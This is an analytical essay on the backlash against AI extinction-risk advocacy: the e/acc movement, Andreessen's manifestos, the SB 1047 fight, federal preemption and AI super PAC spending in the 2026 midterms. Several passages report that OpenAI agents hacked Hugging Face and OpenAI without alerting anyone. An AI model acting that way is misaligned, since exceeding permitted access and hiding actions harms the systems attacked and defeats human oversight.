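The ideas behind the campaign were about twenty years old, and for most of that time specialists debated them among themselves. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces them to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both treated very capable AI as a threat to human survival. It also describes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, as a strong influence.

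Two of those specialists, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, listed several ways people might lose the ability to discuss the danger sensibly. If campaigners raised too many alarms that turned out to be unreasonable, others might stop listening. The subject might also become tied to a political ideology, as climate change had. They listed these as separate risks and did not claim that alarmism would cause politicisation. They also worried that people might understate the danger, and cited research arguing that climate scientists may do this to avoid seeming alarmist.

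On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that more than 30,000 people signed it. No major laboratory paused. A week later Yudkowsky wrote in Time that six months was far too little, and that governments enforcing a worldwide ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. PauseAI held its first demonstrations the same spring.

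The next large push came in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller. A month later the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who had advised President Biden. In 2026, accidents at the AI companies gave campaigners new material.

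### Effective accelerationists

The effective accelerationists, usually written "e/acc", have a name that parodies effective altruism, the movement they opposed. They want AI developed as fast as possible, and many who took up the label simply expected new technology to make life longer and better.

Jezos and bayeslord, the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), set out their case in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours whatever captures and uses more energy, that intelligence and capitalism both help with this, and that people should speed the process up. They thought markets should discover what a new technology is good for, which they called "much better than fear-mongering". They also argued against "AGI alarmists". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

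A reader replied beneath the notes with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her death is the will of the universe. The objection is fair, because a tendency in physics doesn't determine what anyone should want. Advocates of caution also noticed that Jezos had no particular attachment to biological life and expected intelligence to move to other materials. People worried about extinction would see this as accepting the danger they fear and calling it progress.

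The 2023 campaign probably did not create effective accelerationism. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the movement's announcement to May 2022, ten months before the pause letter and six months before ChatGPT. But its founders were clearly responding to earlier warnings that circulated among effective altruists, and The New Atlantis presents the movement as a corrective to years of "doom and gloom" in Silicon Valley. Accelerationism and enthusiasm for free markets already existed, so some group of technology optimists would probably have appeared anyway, though it probably would not have called itself "effective" without effective altruists to react against.

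This mobilisation most resembled the community type. It spread through online friendships among people who mostly worked in technology and had careers at stake. Unlike the New Hampshire housewives, who organised a rally, its members made jokes, held parties and wrote manifestos.

### Marc Andreessen's two manifestos

Effective accelerationism gained a much richer ally in Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). On 6 June 2023, one week after the extinction statement, he published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the firm's website. He called the public's fear of AI a "moral panic" and sorted the people warning about it into Baptists, who sincerely believe in the danger, and bootleggers, who expect to profit from the rules. The names come from the two groups who gained from America's ban on alcohol, and he thought the bootleggers would win. He also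 compared the AI risk movement to an apocalypse cult and cited its talk of airstrikes on data centres, which turned Yudkowsky's most extreme proposal into an argument against everybody else who had signed a letter.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, recorded that summer, Andreessen said that an "anti-AI movement" was under way and that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, Brussels and other capitals. He said he could have tolerated the opinions alone, but the demands for regulation had got to the point where he "couldn't just let that continue". He was therefore reacting to the campaign's progress with governments, as Meyer and Staggenborg would predict.

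His account is only part of the explanation. He also told Stratechery that the industry had a duty to explain itself, and his firm had invested in AI companies. He had been publishing essays in praise of technology since 2011. Without the campaign, he would probably still have written about the benefits of AI, but he would not have compared risk advocates to the Baptists who supported Prohibition.

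His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 had a much wider target. Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". His list of enemy ideas, quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), starts with "existential risk" but also includes sustainability, social responsibility, technology ethics and "the limits of growth". He described them all as part of a six-decade campaign to demoralise society, which would have begun around 1963, the year after *Silent Spring* was published. "The limits of growth" seems to refer to a 1972 book whose lead author was Donella Meadows, later a critic of the nuclear industry's advertising. The manifesto thus made warnings about AI part of a much older quarrel with environmentalists.

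Advocates have replied mainly to Andreessen's claim that AI is a machine and therefore can't want anything. They say a system that pursues a badly chosen goal can do harm without being alive or wanting anything. Andreessen answered that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be too clever to pursue a stupid goal, and that chatbots were already good at moral reasoning. Advocates think that discussing morality is a different skill from acting on it, for both people and machines.

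When asked in 2023 what evidence would change his mind, Andreessen pointed to existing systems and asked, "Are they seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth?" Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that in July 2026 swarms of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face and OpenAI itself without alerting anyone. The incident did not meet his whole test, but advocates can reasonably say that the first part, about seizing control of computers, now seems less far-fetched.

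### The fight over SB 1047

The campaign's first serious attempt at a law was SB 1047, a bill that the Californian state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and submit to outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement.

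Meta, Google, OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations opposed the bill. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz argued that it would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to download and modify, since developers can't control what others do with a copy. OpenAI said that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, organised a letter from founders. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, warned that university research would suffer. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company, so the bill's opponents, like the nuclear industry but to a lesser degree, had trouble finding independent supporters.

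Wiener and his allies replied that hardly any start-up or university could spend $100 million on one model. In August he removed the criminal penalties and a proposed agency from the bill. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Supporters pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured regulating powerful models. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a weaker law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

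The opposition came mainly from the establishment, with support from some founders and professors. It organised after the campaign, in response to a bill the campaign had produced. These opponents mostly cited liability, open software and California's economy as their reasons, rather than the alarm itself, and several publicly agreed that advanced AI might be dangerous.

Technology companies and business groups also lobbied against an AI law that had nothing to do with extinction. In May 2024 Colorado passed rules against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and in 2025 the lobbyists got the rules postponed. The companies would very probably have fought any costly AI law. The campaign determined which one they fought first, and perhaps made them fight harder, because a company can budget for discrimination claims more easily than for a catastrophe.

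### The White House and the state laws

After the veto, the companies looked for a way to deal with all the states at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that November, and in December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can't cancel a state law by itself. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists a single federal law to override the states among the aims the "tech right" still had in November 2026.

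David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, was the official most associated with the effort. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes the rules to suit itself, usually at its competitors' expense. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for most of the states' activity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported exempting smaller firms from SB 53, which applies in full only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His reply is a good answer to the charge of hurting start-ups, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic would gain on its larger rivals.

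Allies of the industry made similar charges against individual politicians. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had written the RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for AI developers. Weigel (2025) reports in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Josh Vlasto, the spokesman for an industry-funded election committee, described Bores as a tool of the effective altruists. Bores said it sounded as if his opponents were "searching for a boogeyman". Vlasto's wider argument was about whether America or China would control AI. Like the nuclear industry's commercials about foreign oil, this argument shifted the discussion away from the technology's dangers and toward foreign enemies.

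Sacks and Vlasto both named the campaign, so the content of their attacks easily passes the test. The policy does not pass as easily. States considered more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, most of them on subjects such as children's safety, faked images and discrimination. Officials reacting only to extinction warnings would have had no reason to override those bills. Trump had also revoked his predecessor's AI order on returning to office in January 2025, and his administration was loosening rules on many industries that nobody had called a threat to humanity. It would almost certainly have resisted AI regulation without any alarm campaign, though it might have blamed a different opponent.

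These officials don't fit any type of mobilisation very well, because they already held power. They were the political allies that Meyer and Staggenborg say an opposition needs. However, not everyone on their own side supported them. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, then one of Trump's best-known supporters in Congress, opposed the override because she wanted states to keep the right to make their own laws. Weigel also found conservatives worried about jobs, children and loneliness.

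### Researchers who called extinction talk a distraction

The pause letter also drew criticism from AI ethics researchers who had been warning about AI for years. Their field studies harms such as biased hiring software, the treatment of workers who label data, and the power of large technology companies. According to Bristow and colleagues, these researchers thought the letter gave too much attention to speculative dangers and ignored harms the industry was already causing.

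Some critics also thought the extinction argument rested on exaggerated claims about what the technology could do. Others objected that a small group, mostly highly educated white men from rich countries, was claiming to speak for humanity. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres went further in 2024 and traced the movement's ideas to eugenics, a charge that *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats. Safety researchers called the charge unfair and answered that a danger is worth preventing whatever else the people worried about it believe.

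The distraction argument itself is easier to assess. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets it out in steps. Talk of extinction supposedly has three effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they recommend regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer discussion towards the future.

If it does all this, the argument concludes, it draws attention away from present harms.

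The article's main reply is that even if these things are happening, extinction talk may not be the cause. Executives are prominent because they are rich and run important companies. Businesses of all kinds prefer to regulate themselves. A wider range of dangers should strengthen the case for regulating now. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also found little sign that extinction headlines make the public care less about immediate harms.

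Concern about catastrophic risk may still have distracted funders, companies and officials, even if it has not distracted the public. *Whose Safety?* offers some evidence of this. It argues that catastrophic risk has shaped the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish, and treats Nvidia's, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", as one of two exceptions. But companies wrote most of these frameworks specifically to deal with catastrophes, and may handle discrimination elsewhere. Showing a distraction would require evidence that money or staff moved from discrimination to catastrophic risk.

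The critics named the letter as their reason for speaking, but it made an existing disagreement more vocal rather than starting a new one. The field was well established by then, and Bristow and colleagues say the tension between the two groups was several years old.

These researchers fit Meyer and Staggenborg's broad definition of a counter-movement but not Zald's narrower one, because most of them want binding rules on AI companies, often the same rules as the safety campaigners. They also did not defend the industry. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described a separate camp, with many members in universities, that dismissed both the optimists and those calling for a pause as "AI hype". Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* likewise rejected effective altruism and effective accelerationism as thin philosophical justifications for the industry's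 usual behaviour. Counting such critics as defenders of AI would overstate the size of the backlash.

There were also many doubters who had never organised. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects objections going back to at least 2014 in order to refute them, including the comparison of AI safety research to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The collection shows that most of the arguments used after the pause letter were already in circulation, which is what Zald meant by a latent counter-movement.

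### Looking for AI's neighbours and workmates

No group in the AI debate closely resembles New Hampshire Voice of Energy. The effective accelerationists are the nearest equivalent among people who build AI, but they are a professional subculture rather than a cross-section of a town.

People living near data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems, have generally organised against them. Gage reports that the industry lost 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, across ten states. The objections were mostly about electricity bills, water and noise, and should not be attributed to warnings about extinction. A data centre employs few people once it is running, so a town has less reason to defend one than to defend a nuclear plant. Building trades unions have backed some projects because their members construct them, as the electrical workers'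 union once backed reactors.

Users are a more promising source of support for a counter-movement. When OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, in August 2025, many people who had grown attached to it protested online, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. These users were angry with OpenAI rather than with safety campaigners, who had taken nothing away from them. If a law removed a popular chatbot, the same people might well turn against the law's supporters, which would be a much better example of backlash than anything ordinary users have done so far.

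### When the industry gives the warning

In 1975 David Comey told nuclear executives to admit the dangers of radiation in public, and predicted that they never would. AI executives have repeatedly admitted the dangers of their technology in public. Some have signed a statement saying that it might contribute to human extinction, which no chief executive of Westinghouse or Monsanto did about the company's products.

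This makes it hard for the industry to form a united opposition. There is division even within OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, founded the super PAC Leading the Future with Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, according to Texas Public Radio. A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections. In September 2026, while Leading the Future campaigned against candidates who favoured regulation, Altman agreed that AI development should slow down.

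The warnings also gave opponents an unusual line of attack. Campaigners against nuclear reactors and GM crops could argue that the companies' financial interests made them hard to trust. Critics of AI risk advocacy can say the same about the campaign itself, because some of its most prominent advocates run companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. An investor like Andreessen can then present himself as the defender of small firms against a cartel.

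Critics who attribute AI companies' warnings to self-interest explain it in two ways. Some, often on the left, say that talk of dangerous superintelligence is marketing, since it makes the product sound powerful. Opponents of regulation say that large companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. This second explanation fits poorly with SB 1047, which Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed. Anthropic's guarded approval of the bill fits somewhat better.

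In another reply, *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares the campaigners' fears, argues that companies using the danger as marketing would not discourage their employees from discussing it, and that worried employees would not keep resigning in order to speak. This is good evidence that the employees are sincere, but weaker evidence about their former bosses, who could believe the warnings and still prefer regulation that suits them.

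### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

Several of these disputes came together within about a week. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post went viral. The attack on Hugging Face had taken place two months earlier. A few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* reports that Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay but said the details still needed work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed "deliberate pacing".

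Legislators became much easier to reach. Soares had struggled to get their attention, but in an account quoted by Mowshowitz, he describes a meeting in Washington with one representative where about six came through the room, asking how much time was left and what they should do. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had already persuaded Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat.

Opponents reacted just as quickly. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, argued against a slowdown. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accused Amodei of trying to create an "AI cartel". It argued that smaller competitors couldn't afford to comply, so companies that had raced ahead would be shutting them out. It also objected that any international agreement would have to include China. Vice President JD Vance asked why the largest companies were begging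 the government to regulate them.

Trump refused to slow down and called for America to move faster. He presented the calls for regulation as a conspiracy and spoke of traitors, according to *AI je novou frontou kulturní války* ("AI is a new front in the culture war"), an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny.

Dossier makes the backlash claim in its purest form, saying that the safety movement had met "remarkably little resistance" until the slowdown campaign provoked a powerful coalition. The first half of that is wrong. By September 2026 the movement's opponents had been publishing manifestos for more than three years, had helped to defeat SB 1047, and had a well-funded election committee. Trump's policy hadn't changed either, since he had opposed restrictions on AI from the start of his term. The tone does seem new. Calling executives traitors is much harsher than complaining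 about red tape, and the executives' calls for a slowdown seem to be the only plausible cause.

Both the campaigners and the agents' attack on Hugging Face contributed to that week's events. The attack gave the executives a reason to speak and their opponents a proposal to resist. As with gun control, an alarming incident probably mobilised both sides.

Ordinary people also seemed to be joining the opposition. Twitter accounts published long threads accusing former employees and organisations that warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting much of this material. He concedes that many well-funded groups are also promoting warnings about AI. If he is right, the apparent community mobilisation was closer to the nuclear industry's Truth Squad, but with undisclosed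 sponsors. But insiders can amplify an opinion that people sincerely hold, and a viral resignation would have annoyed some people without any promotion. Records of who paid for the posts would help show how much of the anger was organised.

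## Election spending for and against AI regulation, 2025 to 2026

The election fight over AI is better documented than the online one, because American super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), while it can be very hard to find out who paid for a social media thread.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with around $100 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. It wanted light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Its leaders were Zac Moffatt, a Republican operative, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide. Vlasto had also been a spokesman for Fairshake, a super PAC through which cryptocurrency companies spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections.

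The new network copied Fairshake's method. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes that method as building a very large fund, spending it against candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving to allies and possible allies in both parties. Much of the effect should come from deterrence, because a legislator who sees a colleague targeted by many hostile advertisements after writing an AI law may decide not to write one.

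According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the main committee passed money to Think Big, which handled Democratic candidates, and to American Mission, which handled Republicans. Build American AI, a non-profit that did not have to name its donors, ran advertisements about policy.

Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025 and $140 million by the following April, but the filings show much less. The main committee reported $50.3 million for 2025, nearly all of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million, and from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), the committee raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm, which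 brings the total to about $75 million. Some of the remaining $65 million may have gone to the non-profit, and some was probably only promised, since a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as "committed".

Some accounts put the Brockmans' political giving at $50 million. That figure includes a separate $25 million donation to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC (The Decoder, *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*).

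### Public First

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, soon founded a rival to Leading the Future called Public First, which supports candidates who want to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Sledge says its goal was to counter Leading the Future's influence. Carson already led a group that lobbied for AI rules, and the industry's money gave him a reason to get involved in elections too.

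The anti-nuclear groups that founded the Safe Energy Communication Council in the 1980s reacted to industry advertising in the same way, but with less than a hundredth of the industry committee's budget. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, so the supporters of regulation may have spent slightly more this time.

They could do so because an AI company helped to pay. Scripps News reports that Public First Action, the network's non-profit, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge writes that Anthropic gave its money on condition that the group not use it on elections, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million. The condition may limit election spending less than it seems to, because the group can use Anthropic's money for lobbying and policy advertisements and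 spend other donations on candidates. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a tracker of the spending, counted $30 million in other donations from undisclosed sources by June 2026.

Public First wanted to represent citizens who were worried about AI, but its largest known donor was a company building AI. It therefore had a legitimacy problem similar to the nuclear industry's.

### Money for both parties

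Both networks had one committee for each party. In the autumn of 2026, the New York Times calculated that their four main super PACs had spent $28 million supporting 21 Democrats and nearly $19 million supporting 30 Republicans, according to Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*.

Leading the Future and Public First often backed candidates from whichever party dominated the district. By mid-March, Leading the Future had supported only Republicans in Texas, The Texas Tribune (2026) found. In Illinois, it spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean, a Democrat, win her primary, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Public First supported Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican.

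Giving to Democrats annoyed the White House. *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reports that a person familiar with Trump's thinking called it "a slap in the face". But a federal law overriding state laws would need 60 votes in the Senate, which neither party was likely to have on its own.

Outside the network, the donors split their money less evenly between the parties. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions at $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Oil companies' donations have shifted towards one party over decades, and AI investors' donations could do the same, though the AI super PACs have not followed that pattern.

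Much of the advertising had little to do with AI. Leading the Future's first television advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "Trump conservative" and mentioned investment in American technology but not AI. The other side also ran advertisements like this. ArcaMax quotes one for Maloy that included Trump's assurance that she "will never let you down", and another that praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies. Voters could not tell from these advertisements that they concerned a dispute over AI, so the advertisements can't have done much to polarise opinion about it.

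### The Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over the Manhattan congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. Leading the Future made him its first target. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes one of the group's advertisements, which warned of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

Think Big spent just over $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) gives $19 million on his side because it counts every super PAC that favoured AI safety. Sledge, using FEC records, reports that the two main networks spent a total of $21.3 million, roughly $2 million less than the sum of the first two figures. The $15 million may be rounded, or it may include spending that Sledge did not count.

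On 23 June 2026 Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Leading the Future's spending may well have hurt Bores, but it is hard to say that this spending caused his defeat, because his supporters had spent about twice as much. Lasher was also a strong candidate, as a former aide to the congressman who was giving up the seat.

The winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of regulation. In his victory speech he told Anthropic and OpenAI, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", evidently thinking that voters would see the two companies as the same kind of intruder. Leading the Future had spent $8 million keeping a legislator who wrote a state AI law out of Congress, and another supporter of AI safety would take his place. The law also remained on the books, so the spending makes more sense as a warning to other legislators.

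### How safety advocates and OpenAI's staff reacted

The Bores race mobilised AI safety advocates, according to NDTV Profit. One new group, Guardrails Alliance, started in June, when the fight over Bores was at its height, explicitly to counter Leading the Future and similar groups. Its organisers had presumably begun planning before he lost, though.

OpenAI employees were also angry. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026) ("For fear of losing talent to Anthropic") summarises internal messages that the news site Semafor had published. Engineers and researchers warned that Brockman's support for the super PAC was damaging the company's reputation and could drive staff to Anthropic. In September he told colleagues that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he and his wife, who had pledged another $25 million, had no plans to give more.

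Democratic congressman Greg Casar took this as proof that "the pressure is working". The Bores race was probably one cause, but Brockman's message came three months after the primary. In that time, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and several AI executives called for a slowdown, which made it awkward for Brockman, as OpenAI's president, to fund opponents of regulation. Some employees had also been uncomfortable since at least February, when Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* reported complaints about his donations to Leading the Future and Trump.

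Brockman's withdrawal shows how vulnerable this kind of counter-movement can be when it depends on a few donors. One couple, one investment firm and the firm's two founders had supplied nearly all of Leading the Future's reported money, so it could lose much of its future income because Brockman's colleagues were unhappy. Ron Conway, the only Democrat among its named donors, distanced himself from it in mid-October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

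### The November results

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending on a competitive race came late, in South Carolina, when Republicans began to fear losing a Senate seat in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The Republican senator, Darline Graham, lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

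Reports of the industry's spending on Graham range from $2 million to $4.8 million. The lowest figure, in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, covers only American Mission. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* also includes Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network. NDTV Profit gives a total just over $4.1 million, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives one just under $4.1 million. Super PACs report spending throughout the last days of a campaign, so these two totals may leave out about $700,000 in late spending. The best estimate for the two committees together is $4.8 million.

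The national totals differ because they cover different things.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | The two main networks, congressional primaries only | Sledge |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| At least $117 million | The two main networks' midterm spending | NDTV Profit |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

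The $117 million is the sum of Public First's $63 million and Leading the Future's $54 million. It probably includes spending that a count of congressional races leaves out, such as policy advertisements and the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. The $63 million is Public First's own figure, so it is less certain.

According to NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, or 85%. Two of the other races had not been called, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, so the total could reach 43, or 90%. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races, or 59%. Both networks claimed success. The winners Public First had helped included Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's.

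### Why the win rates mislead

Most congressional seats are safe for one party, so a donor can get an excellent record by supporting candidates who would win anyway. Suppose, using invented odds, that a super PAC backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 40% chance. It should expect 38 winners from the first group and about 3 from the second, or 41 of 48, even if its money changes nothing. Leading the Future could therefore have had the same record without influencing any race.

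Public First's lower rate is equally hard to interpret, because the group may have spent its money badly or taken on harder races. It spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, and he then lost to a Democrat. But it also spent $600,000 against the Colorado congressman whom Rutinel defeated.

Cryptocurrency and AI groups look less successful when measured by dollars instead of seats. White's *Election results* examined their spending on primaries in 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 (91%), but they spent 28% of their money on the losing side. They tended to spend more per seat where the result was in doubt.

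Counting dollars can also mislead. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, concludes that most of the cryptocurrency and AI industries' money in competitive races backed losers. In her count on the day after the election, $74.7 million had backed losers in these races and $28.3 million had backed winners. But cryptocurrency groups had spent more than $64 million of the losing total trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. Without that race, less than $11 million was on the losing side and most of the remaining money had backed winners, so the combined figures are poor evidence about the AI groups.

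Republicans backed by AI groups did badly in close races, but so did other Republicans. Democrats won control of both houses, with at least 54 Senate seats, according to The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran. Leading the Future's candidates in two other close races, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, both lost. They might have lost by more without its help, or the help might have given their opponents something to attack. Separating these effects would require comparing them with similar Republicans whom no AI group had supported.

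Spending on a safe seat can still be useful to a donor. Many of these seats are decided in the primary, where a few hundred thousand dollars can make an unknown candidate familiar to voters. A donor may also just want a grateful legislator. The test of that gratitude is how the winners vote, and early signs for Leading the Future are mixed. Byron Donalds, whom it supported for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta of California was closer to its position, stressing innovation and competitiveness.

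### Extinction warnings, state laws or Fairshake

Leading the Future's statements are mostly about state laws. When its first advertisements appeared, Moffatt and Vlasto said they supported candidates who would advance a "consistent national regulatory framework" (Leading the Future, 2025). The group's mission statement promises to oppose policies that stifle innovation or help China overtake America in AI, and the people who support those policies. Neither statement mentions extinction. Groups do not always state their real motives, but Build American AI also paid for advertisements that asked Congress for one national standard (Reuters, *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*, 2026).

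The timing also suggests that state laws mattered most. Leading the Future launched about eight weeks after the Senate rejected the proposed ban on state AI laws. The pause letter was more than two years old by then, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had not yet come out. Raising $100 million could easily take longer than eight weeks, so the Senate vote may not have been the trigger, but state legislatures had been considering AI bills all year. Meta set up its own super PACs at about the same time, partly to counter state regulation.

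Warnings about catastrophe more clearly influenced the choice of target. Most state AI bills had nothing to do with catastrophe, yet the network first targeted a candidate who had written a law about the most powerful AI systems, and Vlasto attacked him as a tool of the effective altruists. Safety campaigners had helped put such laws on the agenda, so some of the opposition to state laws was indirectly opposition to those campaigners.

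Brockman's own explanation was that Americans were becoming more cautious about AI, and he wanted to help the few politicians willing to defend it despite its unpopularity. If so, the warnings may have contributed to his decision by making the public more cautious, but people also had other reasons to be wary, including worries about their jobs.

Critics of the cryptocurrency industry warned about fraud and lost savings, but the industry had never faced a mass campaign claiming that it might end humanity. Its super PAC, Fairshake, nevertheless spent $166 million on the 2026 elections, about three times as much as Leading the Future. Rich companies that fear new rules will evidently fund a large super PAC without an extinction campaign to provoke them. The AI industry would therefore probably have built something like Leading the Future anyway, though it might have started later and would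 have needed a different first opponent.

Public First and Guardrails Alliance both said they were formed to counter the AI industry's election spending.

### The comparison with biotech

In 2023, advocates of protest against AI took some comfort from the history of GM crops. European campaigners had overcome a biotech industry that probably spent more on lobbying than AI companies were spending in 2023. The advocates recognised that AI companies' spending could rise quickly.

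Others objected that GM crops and nuclear power were poor guides to AI because much more money was at stake in AI. They argued that earlier campaigners had never faced companies that might be willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that governments had not considered the earlier technologies as important for national competitiveness. Defenders of the comparison replied that companies do not necessarily spend as much as they could, and that the earlier stakes were also large. A 2010 German decision to let reactors run longer was worth about €73 billion in extra profit to the energy companies, and the government reversed it the next year.

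Leading the Future, an AI super PAC network, spent $54 million over about 15 months, or some $43 million a year. Biotech companies spent $140 million on American lobbying from 1998 to 2003, which is about $23 million a year, or roughly $45 million at today's prices. Adjusted for inflation, this one network therefore spent at about the same rate as the whole American biotech lobby. The comparison is rough because it sets election spending against lobbying. It also leaves out what AI companies paid their own lobbyists, so the AI industry's total must be higher.

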